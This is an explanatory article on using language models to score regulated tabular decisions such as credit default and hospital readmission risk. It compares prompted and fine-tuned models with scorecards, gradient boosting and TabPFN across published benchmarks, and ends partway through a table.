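# Using language models as classifiers for regulated tabular decisions

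## What is a regulated tabular decision, and how is it made today?

A regulated tabular decision is a decision about a person that an institution makes from one row of a table, in a field where the law or a regulator limits how the institution may decide. The table has one row per person and one column per named feature, such as income or blood pressure. Lenders and hospitals usually make predictions from these rows using statistical models fitted to the outcomes of past cases. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can attempt the same prediction if someone writes the row out as text.

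A credit card application is the most familiar case. The applicant's income, employer and type of housing are combined with figures from a credit report to form one row. A model uses the row to estimate how likely the applicant is to default (stop paying), and the lender approves or refuses the application. US consumers sent more than 150 million applications to mass-market card issuers in 2024, and the issuers approved 67.7 million, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For general-purpose cards, the approval rate was 41% overall, 84% for applicants in the top tier of credit scores and 13% for those in the lowest tiers. *Credit Card Lending*, a guide for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, describes card banks as highly automated and reliant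 on scoring models.

Hospitals make a similar decision when a patient is about to go home. Staff want to know how likely the patient is to have an unplanned return within 30 days. Many hospitals use the LACE index, which scores length of stay, acuity of admission, comorbidities (the patient's other illnesses) and emergency department visits (*Heart Failure Readmission Prevention Strategies*, 2025). A total of 10 or more marks the patient as high risk, and the hospital may respond with a clinic visit within a week, a home nurse or follow-up calls. A US programme financially penalises hospitals whose 30-day readmission rates exceed the national standard (*LACE Index to Predict the High Risk of 30-Day Readmission*, 2022). In a national survey, 71% of US hospitals reported having predictive AI built into their record systems in 2024, most commonly to predict risks for inpatients (Chang, Owusu-Mensah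 and colleagues, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, 2025).

### Logistic regression and the scorecard

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default (or readmission), the x's are the features in the row and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes of past cases most probable. The total z is the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), so adding to z multiplies the odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which information about an applicant's revolving credit raises the default probability from 10% to 20%. Odds of 1 to 9 become odds of 1 to 4, which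 are 2.25 times as high. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so in a logistic regression that information would add 0.81 to z.

Lenders rarely feed raw numbers into the formula. The usual workflow, which *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) lays out, starts by cutting each feature into bins, such as bands of income, and replacing each bin with a number that expresses how well it separates good payers from bad. This number is the weight of evidence, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) defines it as

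WoE = ln( (g/G) / (b/B) )

where g and b count the non-defaulters and defaulters in the bin, and G and B count them in the whole sample. If a bin holds 10% of the non-defaulters and 20% of the defaulters, its weight of evidence is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. The detour pays off when risk does not rise or fall steadily with a feature, because each bin gets its own value and no straight line has to run through the raw numbers.

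The last step turns the fitted model into a scorecard. Each bin receives points in proportion to its contribution to the log-odds, and an applicant's score is the sum, which anyone can work out by hand, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) points out. By convention the developer chooses a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014) gives the conversion for one scorecard for instalment loans:

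p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.0322 × score − 9.403))

A score of 350 corresponds to a default probability of about 13%, and a score of 400 to about 3%. Each additional 21.5 points doubles the odds that the borrower repays.

The bank then sets a cut-off score and refuses credit below it. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter whose text dates from 2007, puts the normal sample for developing a scoring model at no fewer than 1,000 good accounts and 1,000 bad ones, plus about 750 rejected applicants. The bank never saw whether the rejected applicants would have paid, so developers have to infer it.

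### Gradient boosting

A logistic regression only adds. Suppose that a nearly exhausted credit limit is a bad sign for people with short credit histories and means little for everyone else. Someone has to notice this and build a special feature for it. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can find the pattern without help, but a single small tree makes crude predictions. Gradient boosting, which *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) dates to 2001, adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it:

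1. Give every past case the same starting prediction, the log-odds of the average default rate.
2. Subtract the predicted probability from what happened, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. With an average rate of 20%, each defaulter leaves an error of +0.8 and each repayer an error of −0.2.
3. Fit a small tree that predicts these errors from the features.
4. Add a fraction of the tree's output to the running log-odds, recompute the errors, and go back to step 3. Stop when predictions for cases kept out of the fitting no longer improve.

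The fraction can be very small and the number of trees very large. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) used about 396,000 loans from the US platform LendingClub and trained a model with LightGBM, a common implementation of gradient boosting. They set the fraction at 0.01, allowed up to 10,000 trees with up to 63 end points each, and stopped training if 100 rounds passed without improvement. XGBoost and CatBoost are two other implementations of gradient boosting.

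Boosted trees appeal for tables partly because a tree splits a numerical column by the order of its values, so income in dollars and age in years need no common scale. *TabTune* (2025) attributes their dominance to robustness and simplicity. It attributes the weaker record of neural networks to the mix of feature types in tables, the small size of many datasets and the long lack of the kind of large-scale pretraining that transformed work on language and images. The lead of boosted trees has narrowed, and although they remained strong contenders on the *TabArena* (2025) benchmark, neural networks caught up when the testers gave them more computing time and combined several versions of each.

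*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient boosting is often the strongest machine-learning method in credit research, but that only linear models, which include logistic regression, could claim to be the industry standard in banking. A new method should therefore be compared with two conventional models, meaning models fitted to labelled records of past cases: boosted trees, which are hard to beat on accuracy, and the scorecard, which is easy to inspect.

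### How to tell whether a model is any good

Most comparisons report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Take eight invented applicants, ranked by predicted risk:

| Applicant | Predicted risk of default | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | defaulted |
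| B | 0.45 | repaid |
| C | 0.40 | defaulted |
| D | 0.30 | repaid |
| E | 0.20 | repaid |
| F | 0.15 | defaulted |
| G | 0.10 | repaid |
| H | 0.05 | repaid |

Three defaulters and five repayers make 15 pairs. Defaulter A ranks above all five repayers, C above four and F above two. So 11 of the 15 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.73.

To decide whom to approve, the lender also needs a decision threshold, the level of risk at which it starts to refuse applicants. With a threshold of 0.25, it refuses A, B, C and D. Two of those four defaulted, so precision, the share of flagged cases that turn out bad, is 50%. There were three defaulters in all, so recall, the share of bad cases that are flagged, is 67%. Raising the threshold to 0.50 leaves the model and its AUC unchanged, but the lender now refuses only A, so precision rises to 100% and recall falls to 33%.

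In real readmission data, a score's results depend heavily on the threshold and the population. *Applicability of a previously validated readmission predictive index in medical patients* (2013) covered 127,550 patients in Singapore, of whom 16% scored 10 or more on LACE. Of these high scorers, 18.4% (the precision) had an unplanned readmission within 30 days, against 4.9% of the rest. The counts imply a recall of about 41%, so most of the patients who returned had scored below 10. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions* (2025) reports that the same cut-off marked 41.1% of patients in an Australian hospital as high risk. In *Prediction of 30-Day Readmission in Hospitalized Older Adults Using Comprehensive Geriatric Assessment* (2022), a cut-off of 16 flagged only 8.6% of the patients who returned and correctly left 95.8% of the others unflagged.

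AUCs are also hard to compare between problems. For readmission, a logistic regression in Singapore that combined the LACE result with age, sex, ethnicity and details of the hospital stay reached 0.70. LACE alone reached 0.61 in the Australian hospital (where a logistic regression on ten variables reached 0.62) and 0.59 among the older patients. Loan default seems easier to predict. Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets, and CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree methods, averaged 0.750. TabPFN-3 had the highest average of all, 0.764. It is a tabular foundation model rather than a language model, a network that was pretrained on many tables and reads numbers directly. An AUC of 0.70 would thus be respectable for readmission but mediocre for loans, so a language model's score means little without a conventional model's score on the same data.

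A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among applicants with a predicted risk of 10%, about one in ten should default. The AUC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the ranking, which would stay the same if every number in the table above were halved.

### Why these decisions are regulated

A mistake harms the person described in the row. An applicant who would have repaid is denied credit, or a patient with a falsely low score goes home without the nurse or the early appointment. Errors can also harm some groups more than others, and a model fitted to past cases can reproduce past discrimination. Baesens and colleagues cite evidence that credit scorecards have such biases and that machine-learning models are especially prone to them.

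Three duties affect the choice of model. First, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, meaning the specific factors behind the refusal. Second, lenders must avoid discrimination. The FDIC tells examiners to expect that banks have excluded factors the law forbids, such as race, but the remaining columns may still stand in for the excluded ones. Third, banks must validate their models. Someone independent of the model's design has to test it before the bank uses it, and the bank has to keep comparing its predictions with what happens. Health care has its own rules, and many but not all hospitals check their models locally. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of the hospitals that used predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias.

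### Why anyone would use a language model instead

Scarce data is probably the best reason to use a language model for these decisions. A lender with a new product, or a small hospital, may not have 1,000 bad outcomes to learn from. A language model can make a prediction with no labelled examples (zero-shot) or with a handful (few-shot). Its training text contains a great deal about debt and illness, so it may link missed payments with default without being given any examples, whereas a logistic regression must be fitted to labelled data before it can make predictions.

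Language models now face stronger competition on small datasets, however. When Baesens and colleagues cut nine of their loan datasets to 750 rows each, TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, averaged an AUC of 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. Tabular foundation models still need some labelled rows, so language models avoid this competition only when there are almost none.

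Language models are also attractive because they can read text directly. AlMarri and colleagues dropped the borrower's job title and the loan's title from their data, partly because each column held too many different entries for LightGBM to use well. A language model can read an entry like "night-shift nurse" as written. It can also read a doctor's notes, and perhaps bank transactions. The CFPB reports growing use of bill payments and account cash flows to assess people with little credit history.

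Language models are also more convenient to set up. A conventional model requires feature engineering, training, validation and tuning, and people who can do them. AlMarri and colleagues needed only a prompt that listed the 21 features of a loan and asked for the probability of full repayment. Prompting removes the need for training data, but a regulated lender still needs labelled outcomes to compute an AUC or check calibration, so it saves less work than it appears to.

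The same prompt asked for a brief explanation along with the number. The explanation may be what appeals to lenders most, because they owe applicants reasons, and a language model writes a readable paragraph about the applicant where a scorecard produces a list of points. AlMarri and colleagues treated these paragraphs as "unverified rationales", since a plausible account of a score might not name the factors that produced it.

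## How does a language model turn a table row into a risk score?

A hypothetical credit card applicant has used 88% of the limit on existing cards, made one payment 60 days late, opened the oldest account two years ago, spends 38% of income on debt payments and earns $42,000 a year. A logistic regression or a boosted tree calculates a score from five numbers in a fixed order (88, 1, 2, 38 and 42,000) and doesn't use the column names.

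A language model takes in text and produces text. To get a risk score from one, the user first writes the table row out in words, a step called serialization, and then converts the model's output into a number.

### Writing the row as text

The simplest format is a feature list:

```
card utilisation: 88%
payments 60 days late: 1
age of oldest account: 2 years
debt-to-income ratio: 38%
annual income: $42,000
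```

A sentence template wraps each pair in the same few words:

```
The card utilisation is 88%. The number of payments 60 days
late is 1. The age of the oldest account is 2 years. The
debt-to-income ratio is 38%. The annual income is $42,000.
```

JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data, keeps the row close to its form in the database:

```
{"card_utilisation_pct": 88, "payments_60_days_late": 1,
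 "oldest_account_years": 2, "debt_to_income_pct": 38,
 "annual_income_usd": 42000}
```

A few lines of ordinary code can produce any of these. The developer puts a question after the row, such as "Will this applicant default? Yes or no?", and may add a description of the task or some past applicants with known outcomes.

The sentence template is popular in research. *TabXLLM* (2025), which trains a model for table prediction by reinforcement learning, still writes every feature as "The [feature] is [value]." Language models process text as tokens (short words, parts of long words, or a few digits), and providers charge by the token. *TabSHAP* (2026) uses bare pairs such as "age:50" to save tokens. A comma-separated row is also short, but *Innovative tokenisation of structured data for LLM training* (2025) warns that its separators can be ambiguous. For example, the comma in "$42,000" looks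 like a column break.

### Getting a number back

At each step a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for what comes next. Suppose that after the question about our applicant the model gives "Yes" a probability of 12% and "No" 48%, with the other 40% spread over tokens such as "The" and "Based". The developer drops everything except the two answers and rescales:

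p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) = 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20

In terms of the logits z, this is

p = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z_yes − z_no)))

The last expression has the same form as logistic regression, with the difference between two logits in place of the weighted sum of features. But a logistic regression is fitted to recorded defaults, while the 0.20 here is a prediction about the next word, and nobody has yet compared it with how often such applicants default.

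This method needs no labelled rows, but it needs access to the token probabilities. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) compared it on 32 real datasets with letting the model write out an answer. With no labelled examples, reading the token probabilities was about 4.5 times as fast. It lowered the average AUC by 0.09 for the smallest model, which had 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), but by only about 0.01 for one with 14 billion. The comparison excluded OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because its interface did not expose these probabilities.

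The developer can instead ask the model to write a number, as AlMarri and colleagues did with their LendingClub loans. This works with any model that returns text, but the scores tend to be coarse. Researchers at the card network Visa asked leading models to score 10,000 payment transactions from 1 to 1,000 (Dou, Jain and colleagues, 2026, in *VRLLM*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 266 different values, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 used 114, and Claude Opus 4.5 used fewer than 50. With 50 values, an average of about 200 transactions share each score. A lender could not rank applicants who share a score or set a cut-off between them.

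Fine-tuning uses labelled rows to adjust the model's parameters so that the correct answer token becomes more probable after each row. Training a small set of added parameters is usually enough. Dou and colleagues trained 22.5 million, 1.8% of the total, in a version of Meta's Llama with about a billion parameters. They then calculated the score from the tokens "0" and "1" with the formula above.

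A fourth method uses the model's embedding of the row instead of a generated answer. The embedding is a long list of numbers that the model computes while processing the row, and the developer fits a logistic regression with those numbers as features. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) takes embeddings from an off-the-shelf model one row at a time, which avoids the steep rise in computation from putting many rows into one prompt. *TabEmbed* (2026) introduces a benchmark for such embeddings that tests how well a linear boundary separates the classes. Researchers have also tried embeddings on health records. The drawback for a lender is that the regression's weights apply to unnamed positions in the embedding rather than to features such as income or late payments, so the lender can't read the regression as a scorecard, even though it looks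 like one.

| Method | Needs labelled rows? | Needs more than the model's text output? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probabilities | No | Yes, the token probabilities |
| A number the model writes | No | No |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, the parameters or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Embedding plus logistic regression | Yes | Yes, the embedding |

Since October 2026, lenders have also been able to buy a service that returns the probability directly. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release of this service, which accepts JSON and answers only questions with a bounded set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, it returns only a probability. *Release* (Willison, 2026) shows it returning 0.0 when asked whether a photograph of pelicans contains mammals. Developers don't have to extract the score themselves, but the service's scores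 are coarse too, with fewer than 50 different values in the Visa test.

### TabLLM

Most later work builds on *TabLLM* (Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues, 2023), first circulated in 2022. LIFT, a close forerunner, fine-tuned GPT-3 and GPT-J on serialized rows, but *TabLLM* examined the wording of the row and very small samples much more closely. It used T0, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and took the score from the probabilities of the answer tokens. Its "few-shot" results come from fine-tuning T0 on the labelled rows, whereas in many later papers the term means placing the rows in the prompt.

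TabLLM tested nine serializations. Five were serious candidates: a list, the sentence template, and three in which another language model rewrote the row as prose. The other four removed or scrambled information to test what T0 relied on.

With no labelled rows, the sentence template did best on nine public datasets, but by eight labelled rows it no longer had an advantage over the plain list. Rows that language models rewrote as prose did worse than the template. The models sometimes left out features or made things up, as when GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to a row about a car. In a credit file, a similar addition would be an invented fact about the applicant.

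Attaching the wrong column names to the values, so that 88% might appear as the debt-to-income ratio, made predictions worse with up to 16 labelled rows. Scrambling the values made them even worse. By 256 rows the formats performed about equally well, because T0 had learned even the scrambled associations during fine-tuning.

The AUCs below come from two of the public datasets. One records whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, and the other labels 1,000 German credit applicants as good or bad risks.

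| Labelled rows | 0 | 4 | 32 | 256 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, TabLLM | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Census income, XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Census income, TabPFN | – | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| German credit, TabLLM | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| German credit, XGBoost | – | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| German credit, TabPFN | – | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

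On the census data, T0 reached 0.84 without any labelled rows, and XGBoost needed 128 to match it. The columns hold education levels and occupations in plain words, and T0 had presumably learned from its training text that people with doctorates tend to earn more than farm workers. On German credit, without labelled rows, its ranking was barely better than chance. A few labelled rows improved it a great deal, but XGBoost matched T0 by 256 rows and was well ahead with all the data. The FDIC's normal minimum sample for a scoring model is far larger than 256 rows.

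### What later methods added

Jaitly, Shah and colleagues (2023) looked for a better format in *Towards Better Serialization of Tabular Data for Few-shot Classification*. Writing rows in LaTeX, a typesetting language, raised the AUC with no labelled rows from 0.485 to 0.686 on a vehicle insurance fraud dataset. With 64 labelled rows, LaTeX scored 0.962 and the sentence template 0.954. These results come from one dataset, and memory limits forced the researchers to drop some columns from the longer formats. Grushina and colleagues compared five formats on 32 datasets and found that the choice of format mattered less than whether the prompt named the columns and described the task.

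Labelled examples in the prompt improve predictions, but the gains shrink quickly as more are added. For one mid-sized model in the same study, the first four examples added 0.035 to the AUC, while going from 16 to 64 added only 0.021. Those examples were chosen at random, but a developer can instead retrieve past cases that resemble the new one. For our applicant, these might be other people with short histories and nearly exhausted limits. *TabGemma* (2025) first trains Google's Gemma 3 further to fill in missing table values, then retrieves labelled rows to place in front of each new case.

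Another approach condenses the labelled rows into rules. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect*, have boosted trees prepare the prompt:

1. Fit XGBoost to the labelled rows and group the rows by where they end up in its first tree.
2. Ask a strong language model to summarise each group as plain-language rules, then merge them. A rule that covers our applicant might read "heavy card use with a recent late payment usually ends in default".
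3. Choose as examples the rows about which XGBoost is most certain.
4. Test a cheaper language model on the rows about which XGBoost is least certain, and have the strong model write extra rules from its mistakes.
5. Give the cheaper model the rules, the examples and the new row.

With 16 to 128 labelled rows and a small open model, Mistral 7B, this produced an average F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 64.8% over TabLLM's nine public datasets. TabLLM's method with the same model got 55.6%, and XGBoost alone got 52.5%. On German credit the gain was only from 80.9% to 81.9%, and both scores may be no better than calling everyone a good risk. That would score 82% if F1 treats good risks as the class to find, because 70% of the people in that dataset are good risks.

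How well rules work also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Grushina and colleagues supplied rules without a description of the task, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. Adding the description raised them to between 0.73 and 0.86. These results are probably close to a best case, because the language model that wrote the rules had also generated the datasets.

The largest gains came from the opposite strategy, fine-tuning on an enormous number of labels. Dou and colleagues trained their small Llama on billions of Visa transactions to detect a rare class that the company does not disclose. At Visa's chosen false-alarm rate, the model caught 38.3% of the rare cases, against 37.5% for Visa's specialised production model. Averaging the two models' scores caught 45.9%, so each model found cases that the other missed. XGBoost caught only 6.5%, but it received merchants as arbitrary code numbers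 and treated their order as meaningful, so the production model is the fairer comparison. The leading general models, prompted without examples, caught none of the cases at that false-alarm rate. The Llama therefore needed the labels, but it also depended on its earlier training on text. In smaller tests, on up to 160 million transactions, it did much worse when Dou and colleagues reset its main layers before fine-tuning, and consistently worse when they replaced merchants' names with arbitrary codes.

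### Numbers and unnamed columns

A tree can test directly whether income is below $40,000, but a language model first receives the number in pieces. Dou and colleagues describe how the tokenizer of Llama 3, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits 3125 into "312" and "5". In the same way, our applicant's income, written as 42000, would become "420" and "00", while an income of 4200 would become "420" and "0". The two start with the same token although one is ten times the other. The tokens don't show which amount is larger, so the model must learn that in training.

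Dou and colleagues changed one feature of a transaction at a time and measured the effect on its risk score. Moving a transaction into a higher band of dollar amounts raised the score, although the bands had similar rates of the rare class in the training data. They suspect that the model learned to associate large amounts with risk during its original training on text, and that the association survived fine-tuning. It may be justified once other features are held constant, but a lender would want to know that a model's scores can reflect assumptions from before fine-tuning.

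Column names connect a number to anything in the training text. Suppose the bank's database calls the five columns V1 to V5, so our applicant becomes "V1: 88, V2: 1, V3: 2, V4: 38, V5: 42000". A fitted logistic regression gives the same prediction as before, but a language model without examples no longer has any reason to connect 88 with debt. The weight-of-evidence values in a scorecard cause the same problem, since an income band written as −0.69 is unrecognisable as income.

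Grushina and colleagues measured the loss on 24 public datasets. With placeholder names and no description of the task, GPT-4o-mini averaged an AUC of 0.625 without examples. Real column names raised it to 0.682, and a task description took it to about 0.73. With 64 labelled examples in the prompt, the gap between the fullest and the barest version shrank from 0.10 to 0.03. (These averages flatter the models slightly, because the study counts an AUC of 0.40 as 0.60, on the ground that one could reverse the ranking. A lender with no labelled rows could not know that the ranking needed reversing.)

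With enough labeled training rows, a model can do without column names. In Visa's tests, descriptive column names helped when the model had a million training rows, but at the largest scale tested, up to 160 million, bare values in a fixed order did best. The fine-tuned model also learned to use an internal product code by raising or lowering the score according to how often that code had been positive in training. This doesn't help with a code that never appeared in training. Readable values carry over better to new cases. On transactions with merchants absent from the training data, the language model, which was given merchants' names, kept 81.5% of its usual recall, while the production model kept 68.0%.

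### Why TabPFN is a different kind of model

A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN resembles a language model in that it is pretrained and works from examples, but it receives our applicant as the same five numbers that a boosted tree would get. It also takes a table of past applicants with their outcomes, and it returns a probability without being refitted. Because it was pretrained on synthetic tables, it has learned how features and outcomes tend to be related in tables generally but nothing about debt, and renaming the columns V1 to V5 would not make its predictions worse.

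That design requires labelled rows and makes good use of them. In tests by Grushina and colleagues, TabPFN-3 Plus improved from an AUC of 0.696 with four rows to 0.845 with 64, higher than any language model they tried. A language model did better on eight industrial datasets with free-text columns such as product reviews or job descriptions. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.687 using only the text columns and no examples, while TabPFN-3 Plus scored 0.539 with 16 labelled rows.

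Very large tables are also a problem, because the model has to hold its examples in memory. Dou and colleagues tested four tabular foundation models and could fit 800,000 transactions on one graphics processor for each. The models caught between 3.2% and 6.1% of the rare cases, fewer than either boosted-tree model trained on the full data.

### What one decision costs

Our applicant's five features and the question take roughly 100 tokens. Real files are longer. Visa's rows, with hundreds of features, took 600 to 1,300 tokens each, so 1,000 is a reasonable estimate for a full credit file.

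OpenAI's decision service costs $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026). At 1,000 input tokens per applicant, that is a hundredth of a cent each, or $100 per million applicants. A written explanation costs extra. GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced general model, launched at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026). With the same input and a 200-token explanation, each decision would cost 0.4 cents, so scoring the roughly 150 million US card applications of 2024 would cost about $600,000. Including sixteen full-length examples in the prompt would multiply the input by 17, although providers discount text they have already processed for an earlier request.

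A tree ensemble needs far less computation than a language model, but the difference hardly matters when a lender scores each applicant only once. The largest model that AlMarri and colleagues allowed, with 10,000 trees of 63 end points each, needs about 60,000 yes-or-no comparisons per applicant if the trees are balanced. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even one with a billion parameters needs about two trillion operations for a 1,000-token file, some 30 million times as many. The difference matters more at high volume. Visa processed 257.5 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year, and scoring them all at a hundredth of a cent each would cost about $26 million. It also matters when a lender has to score the same applicant many times with altered features to find out what drove the result. Doing this 1,000 times on GPT-6 Sol, without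 written explanations, would cost about $2 per applicant.

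## Do language models predict loan default as well as conventional models?

In published tests on loan default, conventional models fitted to tens of thousands of past cases have ranked borrowers better than prompted language models. The AUC gaps in the two most direct comparisons were 0.06 and 0.07. With only about a thousand labelled loans, the two approaches perform about equally well.

### LendingClub, with and without the lender's own grade

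AlMarri and colleagues trained LightGBM on 80% of their LendingClub loans and tested every model on the other 79,200. LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73. They prompted three small open language models without examples, and all three did worse. Google's Gemma 2 reached 0.67, Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 0.65 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 reached 0.61. Combining Gemma with LightGBM gave 0.70, which is worse than LightGBM alone.

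The 21 features in the prompt included the loan's grade, sub-grade and interest rate. LendingClub assigned the grades with its own risk model and used them to price the loans. Each language model could therefore have ranked the loans fairly well by copying the sub-grade, which summarizes the borrower's risk on a scale from A1 to G5. Of the ten features that AlMarri and colleagues tabulate, the grade mattered most for all three language models. LightGBM received the same features, so the comparison between models is fair, but the 0.67 is a poor guide to how well Gemma would assess an applicant who doesn't yet have a grade.

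Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closer to that task in *JevRisk*. They also used LendingClub loans, but they describe the inputs as the application (job title, income, housing, loan purpose and so on) and a summary of the credit report, and do not mention the grade. They fitted conventional models to loans from 2013 and 2014 and tested on loans from 2015. Their language model was Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. Jev reached 0.651 without any labelled loans, compared with 0.678 for boosted trees fitted to all 262,992 earlier loans.

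That gap is less than half as large as the one between Gemma and LightGBM. Jev may be better at predicting default than Gemma. But the trees also had less information, and their AUC was about 0.05 below LightGBM's in the earlier test.

### Claude on credit card clients

*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) gives the fullest comparison of a recent general-purpose language model with conventional models. It uses a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 22.1% of whom defaulted. The 23 features cover credit limit, sex, education, marital status, age and several months of bills, payments and late-payment codes. The clients already had cards, so the task is closer to monitoring existing accounts than to judging new applications.

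Datta and Prahallad fitted the conventional models to 24,000 clients and compared all the models on 2,000 of the remaining clients. The language model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with extended reasoning switched off. They gave it 12 labelled examples, half of them defaulters, and then 20 clients at a time. It returned a yes-or-no prediction and a probability for each client.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 |
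|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.708 | 0.247 | 0.366 |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 0.668 | 0.373 | 0.479 |
| AdaBoost | 0.793 | 0.698 | 0.351 | 0.467 |
| Claude, all 23 features | 0.719 | 0.525 | 0.473 | 0.498 |
| Claude, 8 features | 0.723 | 0.515 | 0.543 | 0.529 |

(A random forest averages many trees grown independently, and AdaBoost is an early form of boosting.)

Claude came last on ranking, though only 0.014 behind logistic regression, a difference that could be due to chance with 2,000 clients. But this logistic regression used the columns without the binning that goes into a scorecard, and a real scorecard would probably have done better.

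Prompting techniques made little difference to the ranking. Telling Claude to act as a trained random forest, with or without a list of the features the forest relied on, had no significant effect. Showing only the forest's eight most important features raised recall by 0.071 but barely changed the AUC. Using the forest to pick the 12 examples lowered recall by 0.125 when the examples were borderline clients and by 0.070 when they were typical ones.

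### Does the language model catch more defaulters?

Datta and Prahallad instead emphasise that Claude had higher recall and F1 than any of the conventional models in the table. Of the 2,000 clients, 442 defaulted. Based on the reported rates, the forest flagged about 247 clients, of whom 165 defaulted. Claude, given all the features, flagged about 398, of whom 209 defaulted. So Claude caught 44 more defaulters than the forest, but also flagged 107 more clients who went on to pay.

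Lowering any model's threshold can produce that trade-off. Datta and Prahallad don't state the forest's threshold, but it was presumably the usual 50%, which is high for a group in which 22% default. Half of Claude's examples were defaulters, which may have led it to flag more people.

In another experiment in the same paper, meant to test ways of handling rare defaults, Datta and Prahallad refitted the forest with extra weight on defaulters and tested it on all 6,000 held-out clients. Its F1 rose to 0.538, above the 0.529 of Claude's best prompt. A forest fitted to data with the defaulters repeated had a recall of 0.561 and an F1 of 0.537, which imply a precision of about 0.515. Claude's best prompt had the same precision and a recall of 0.543. The test sets differ, but the larger one doesn't look any easier, since the ordinary forest's F1 was 0.458 there and 0.479 on the smaller one. Claude's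 recall therefore seems to have been higher than the ordinary forest's because of where the threshold was set, and a lender could get the same recall from the forest by moving its threshold.

### Combining the two

In the most successful hybrid, Claude's prompt contained the eight features plus the forest's predicted probability and classification. This raised Claude's AUC to 0.782, with a recall of 0.491. Datta and Prahallad recommend this hybrid because it ranks borrowers about as well as the forest and catches more defaulters.

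The recommendation is hard to accept. The forest alone had an AUC of 0.790, and the hybrid's was 0.008 lower, a statistically significant difference. Claude made the forest's ranking slightly worse and flagged more people. Lowering the forest's threshold would also flag more people, at no cost and without damaging the ranking. Adding the probabilities from logistic regression and AdaBoost to the prompt didn't help either (AUC 0.776).

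The reverse combination gained nothing. When the forest received Claude's verdict and probability as two additional features, its AUC changed by −0.002 and its F1 by −0.004, neither of them significant. Oddly, the forest ranked Claude's probability as its most important input. The likely explanation is that Claude had compressed the same columns into one convenient number, which contained nothing that the forest couldn't work out for itself. (These forests learned from only about 1,600 clients each, so if anything they had more use for outside help than a forest fitted to 24,000.)

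Both hybrids, like the failed combination of Gemma and LightGBM, gave the two models the same information. Visa's fine-tuned Llama, which did complement the production model, could also read merchants' names. A language model given text that isn't in the table might complement a credit model too, but Datta and Prahallad didn't test that.

### When labelled loans are scarce

The case for a language model is better when a lender has few past loans. To test it, Yang and colleagues fitted conventional models to random samples of different sizes. Besides LendingClub they used Home Credit, a consumer lender that published 307,511 real applications, 8% of which led to payment difficulties. The AUCs were as follows:

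| Labelled loans | 0 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit, Jev | 0.628 | – | – | – |
| Home Credit, logistic regression | – | 0.587 | 0.640 | 0.673 |
| Home Credit, boosted trees | – | 0.564 | 0.610 | 0.630 |
| Home Credit, TabPFN | – | 0.580 | 0.628 | 0.664 |
| LendingClub, Jev | 0.651 | – | – | – |
| LendingClub, logistic regression | – | 0.594 | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| LendingClub, boosted trees | – | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.609 |
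| LendingClub, TabPFN | – | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.656 |

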